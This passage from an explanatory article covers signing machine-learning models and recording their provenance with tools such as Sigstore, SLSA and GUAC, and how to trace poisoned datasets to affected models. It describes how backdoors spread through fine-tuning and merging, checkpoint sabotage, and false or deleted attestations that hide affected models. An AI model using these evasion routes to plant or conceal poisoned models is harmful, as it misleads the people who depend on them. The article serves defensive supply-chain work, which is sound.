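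Maruseac recommends signing a model when training ends. Kaggle's library signs it automatically at upload, so the signature can't reveal tampering after training but before upload. The library also signs with the uploader's account, so if a thief takes over that account, it may sign the thief's model in the owner's name. Meiklejohn and colleagues cited leaked Hugging Face tokens, which suggest that this is a realistic risk for any hub that copies the design.

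Even a signature from the right publisher doesn't show whether a model is safe. According to the abstract in UC OSPO Network's *Technical Session* (2025), users would be able to confirm that their models are "exactly those produced by trusted developers". The signature is useful only once the user has decided whom to trust. A trusted developer may be malicious, or may have unknowingly trained on poisoned data. When Google announced version 1.0, it said its guarantee held only if nobody had compromised the training infrastructure.

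The sabotage Maruseac described on the podcast shows why that condition matters. If an intern corrupts a checkpoint and the training job continues from it, the company will sign the damaged model, and every later signature check will pass. The company could sign each checkpoint as the job saves it and verify it before restarting, which would expose a change to the saved file. It would not detect interference with the training itself, or stop a saboteur who could sign the altered checkpoint with the job's identity.

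CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) treats a signature as a claim by an identified person or organisation, which may be false. Users decide which signers to believe, and can trust a signer less if it has lied. The signature makes it harder for the signer to deny responsibility, and Sigstore's log can help investigators find other models signed under the same identity. The signature can't reveal the problem itself, so both help only after someone has discovered it.

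People who use a model through a website or programming interface get even less from signing, because they never receive the files. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif noted that Sigstore signatures cover stored model files but not a running model's answers. A customer who pays for one model can't tell from its signature whether the company is running another.

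## How does he propose to trace a faulty model to its cause?

Maruseac and Parth Patel began the abstract for their 2024 SigstoreCon talk, "Papers, Please", with a model that tells people to put glue on pizza. They said an investigator must identify the bad model, find out why it is bad, and find every other model with the same problem (the "blast radius"). The cause might be an accident in the training data or a deliberate act. To find out which, the investigator needs the model's provenance as well as its signature.

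Even complete records of how a model was made would not explain every bad answer. If a search assistant picks up the glue tip from a web page it fetches while answering, the cause isn't in the model's history.

For the other cases, the speakers proposed two existing tools. One is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for producing provenance and grading how well it is protected. Google published it in 2021, adapting an internal system that stops any one person from changing production code without approval, according to the 2024 white paper by Chaudhuri and colleagues. SLSA provenance is a type of attestation, which SLSA's *Software attestations* defines as an authenticated statement about one or more artifacts. It treats attestations as a generalisation of ordinary signatures, which cover only the artifact or its hash.

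The other tool, GUAC (Graph for Understanding Artifact Composition), joins such records into a searchable graph. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) illustrates its use with Log4j, a Java component with a notorious flaw. A company with GUAC could find out whether and where it was affected. This was hard to do by hand because Log4j was as many as twelve layers down in some programs' dependencies.

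### What the records must cover

A model usually goes through more steps than an ordinary package, from fine-tuning to format conversion. In OpenSSF (2024), the podcast with David LaBianca and Jay White, Maruseac said developers should record each step.

Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that a combined model can inherit a backdoor from any of the models it was built from, just as a fine-tuned model can from its original. Cleaning a dataset produces a new dataset, which needs its own record and a link to the original. They would also record the training framework, in case its developers later find an arithmetic bug, and the role of human raters, who might have rewarded bad answers on purpose.

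Quantization and conversion change a model's files and therefore its hash, so without a record nothing connects the new model to the old one.

Maruseac's 2024 talk at SOSS Community Day Europe, on securing generative AI, covered much the same steps. He wrote in the abstract that governments had already issued orders and guidance on secure AI development, but that people lacked a detailed account of how to follow them with open source tools. "Papers, Please", two months later, was narrower and named the tools.

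### Following a poisoned dataset

Suppose a company trains model A on dataset D. Someone else fine-tunes A into B, a third person quantizes B into C, and a developer builds an application on C. If everyone keeps records, GUAC receives four:

| Step | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Dataset D | Model A |
| Fine-tuning | Model A, the fine-tuner's own data | Model B |
| Quantization | Model B | Model C |
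| Building the application | Model C, ordinary code | Application |

Each record identifies its inputs and output by hash. Because the output hash in the first record matches an input hash in the second, the program can join the two. When researchers discover that D is poisoned, an investigator can search for everything made from it. In simplified form (GUAC has its own query language), the search is:

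```
affected = {D}
repeat:
    add every output whose record lists
    something in "affected" as an input
until nothing new turns up
```

The first round adds A, the second adds B, the third adds C, and the fourth adds the application. These all need to be checked, but some may be harmless because later training can weaken the effect of poisoned data. Similarly, an ordinary program can include a vulnerable component but never run the vulnerable part.

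To investigate the glue advice, someone would search back from the application through C, B and A to D. This search also turns up the fine-tuner's own data, and it can't show whether that data or D caused the problem. Testing A would help, because if A already recommends glue, the problem probably came before the fine-tuning.

Suppose the fine-tuner never recorded the step from A to B. The search from D then finds A but misses B, C and the application, and nothing in the results warns the investigator that the list of affected models is incomplete. The backward search does show the gap, because it reaches B and finds no record of where B came from. A cautious company could list every model of unknown origin and treat them all as possibly affected.

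### Joining the records, and saving money

In the abstract for their June 2025 Denver talk, "From Model to Trust", Maruseac and Wickens (2025) proposed extending model signing to datasets and related files, with all the hashes in a single manifest. They would then combine the signatures with SLSA provenance, model cards and AIBOMs (AI bills of materials, which list a system's components) and analyse everything in GUAC. A user could find out which datasets went into a model, or which models and agents had learned from a poisoned dataset, before anyone deployed them. They described the talk as groundwork for this, so it is not evidence that such a system was running.

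The AIBOM was a newer part of the plan. In 2024, Chaudhuri and colleagues doubted that the industry needed one, because provenance and model cards could together hold the same information, though they said they might change their minds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) lists support for AIBOMs from the US cybersecurity agency CISA in 2023 and from the G7 countries' agencies in 2025 and 2026. On the OpenSSF podcast in July 2026, Maruseac presented the AIBOM as something GUAC could generate automatically from the records, so that people would not have to search through old spreadsheets.

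He also argues that the records save money. In his July 2025 abstract for the SciPy conference, Maruseac wrote that a secure pipeline would let companies keep costs down, and the white paper gives the main reason. A company with provenance for every step can automatically reject a bad dataset before training starts. Otherwise it may discover the problem at the final review, after paying for the training and testing. In his 2026 example, which involved no attacker, a dataset becomes too old, somebody marks it as withdrawn, and GUAC lists the models that need retraining. If a company has 40 models in use and trained three of them on that dataset, it needs to retrain only those three.

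This is plausible, but Maruseac gives no figures for the savings or for the cost of keeping the records. Chaudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that provenance is difficult to add to training systems that already exist. They describe three ways to collect it:

- Programs that load data and save models can log what they read and write, but engineers have to cover every such program.
- Storage systems may already log every file access, but it is often hard to work out which model an access belonged to.
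- A sandbox can block any file that a training job hasn't declared and record the rest, but the organisation has to make every team use it.

The savings also go mostly to large companies with many expensive models. A hobbyist who quantizes one model gains very little from recording the step, and the benefit goes to people who later build on that model.

### Too many signature files

More records also mean more files, because the current signature format allows only one statement per file, as Maruseac explained on the podcast in July 2026. A publisher might want to attest that one model is a quantized version of another, or that a model got a certain score on a test. After a long chain of such steps, a model with a few weight files could have tens of signature and attestation files beside it.

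Ralph Bean, an engineer at Red Hat, worked through a case on GitHub in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*. He followed a model from its producer through Hugging Face to a company's security team, internal registry and quality testers, each adding signed statements. By the end, there were two model files and eight attestation files.

Bean recommended putting all the statements into one JSONL file, where every line is a separate piece of structured data. Each line would hold one statement with its own signature, and anybody could add a line later. Maruseac described the same proposal on the podcast but warned that somebody could delete a line and that some tools won't be able to interpret every kind of statement.

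Deletion is a problem because each signature protects only its own line. Changing a word in line three invalidates that line's signature, but removing the line leaves the other signatures valid, and nothing in the file shows how many lines there should be. Deleting a line also doesn't require anyone's key. In the earlier example, someone could delete the line that connects B to A and recreate the gap that hid the poisoned models.

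If the producer signed the whole file, the next person to add a test result would change the file's hash and break the producer's signature. For this reason, Bean argued in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that the model's signature should leave the other statements out. Some deletions are also legitimate, since he expected a company's security team to drop statements it didn't need. He proposed that users set their own rules, such as refusing any model without provenance signed by a particular producer.

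Such a rule works for statements that the user expects. It doesn't help with an unexpected warning, such as a signed notice that the model failed a security scan, because a user who has never heard of the notice won't notice that it's missing. The signing tool uses the statement layout from in-toto, a project whose specification for attestation bundles says that deletion should cause no trouble for statements that follow its "monotonic principle", meaning that ignoring a statement can never turn a refusal into an approval. A passed test meets that condition because the user refuses the model without it, but a warning doesn't. Users therefore need to get warnings from somewhere an attacker can't edit, such as their own copy of GUAC.

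Under the same specification, programs must ignore lines they don't recognise, which deals with Maruseac's second problem. They also must not depend on the order of the lines. Code that Bean submitted in December 2025, in *Implement append functionality for claims.jsonl attestations*, broke this rule by reading only the last line, to stay compatible with older signatures. Anyone who reordered the file could have changed which statement the program checked.

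Maruseac wanted the feature in the next release if it could be made compatible with both older and newer versions. In April 2026 Bean closed that submission and moved the work into another. A related change, *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures* (Bean, 2025), stalled the same month while the group waited for Maruseac to propose a general rule on which files may be left out of a signature. In July he said the group was still discussing the format.

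### Signing an agent's instructions

Maruseac also wants to sign the files that direct AI agents. He named agent cards, which describe an agent to other software; AGENTS.md, which contains instructions for agents working on a project; and skill files, which explain how to do a particular task. He said the only real change to the signing library would be a new label for what the folder contains.

In NVIDIA's procedure for signing skills, the publisher scans the skill, resolves or accepts the findings, completes a card describing the skill, and only then signs the folder. NVIDIA recommends using the signature together with the scan and the card.

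Maruseac's main argument for signing models is that nobody can read the weights. The case for signing skill files is different, because people can read them and a scanner can search them for suspicious commands. The signature shows that the user has the same files that the publisher checked.

### Claims, gaps and lies

LaBianca said on the OpenSSF podcast in 2024 that a chief technology officer wants a claim they can make publicly about a whole application, including its fine-tuning and prompts, rather than a provenance statement. If a customer asks whether a product used any data that the data's owner had restricted to Europe, a graph of hashes is a poor answer.

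Maruseac's plan partly meets this, since a program can check the records against a rule and produce a yes or no. CoSAI's paper on signing, which he helped edit, also allows signed claims about a model's properties, such as a test score. But the answer depends on the quality of the records. If nobody wrote down where the data was allowed, GUAC can't supply the answer afterwards.

The plan also depends on every producer keeping records, which is a harder problem to fix. CoSAI recommends that systems fall back on partial checks when earlier producers have left no records, which lets a company keep working but doesn't find the missing models. The plan is much more realistic inside one company, which can require records from all its teams, than across a public hub. Maruseac called complete records an "ideal future", perhaps a few years away, depending on how many people contribute. End-to-end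 provenance was first on the list of the working group's projects for his May 2026 panel at Open Source Summit.

Producers can also lie. A fine-tuner could sign a statement that B came from a clean model when it came from A, and the signature would be valid. SLSA's higher levels aim to prevent this by having a system outside the trainer's control write the record. Chaudhuri and colleagues found this particularly hard for models, because training is slow, uses a lot of computing power and is difficult to isolate.

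Marcela Melara of Intel presented another approach, Atlas, at the September 2025 Tech Talk. According to her slides for OpenSSF, Atlas builds a graph of a model's history that others can verify cryptographically, and it relies on trusted execution hardware, which can certify what ran on it. To fake the step, the fine-tuner would have to defeat the hardware as well as sign a false statement. Users would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the hardware could correctly certify that a model was trained on D even if nobody yet knew that D was poisoned.
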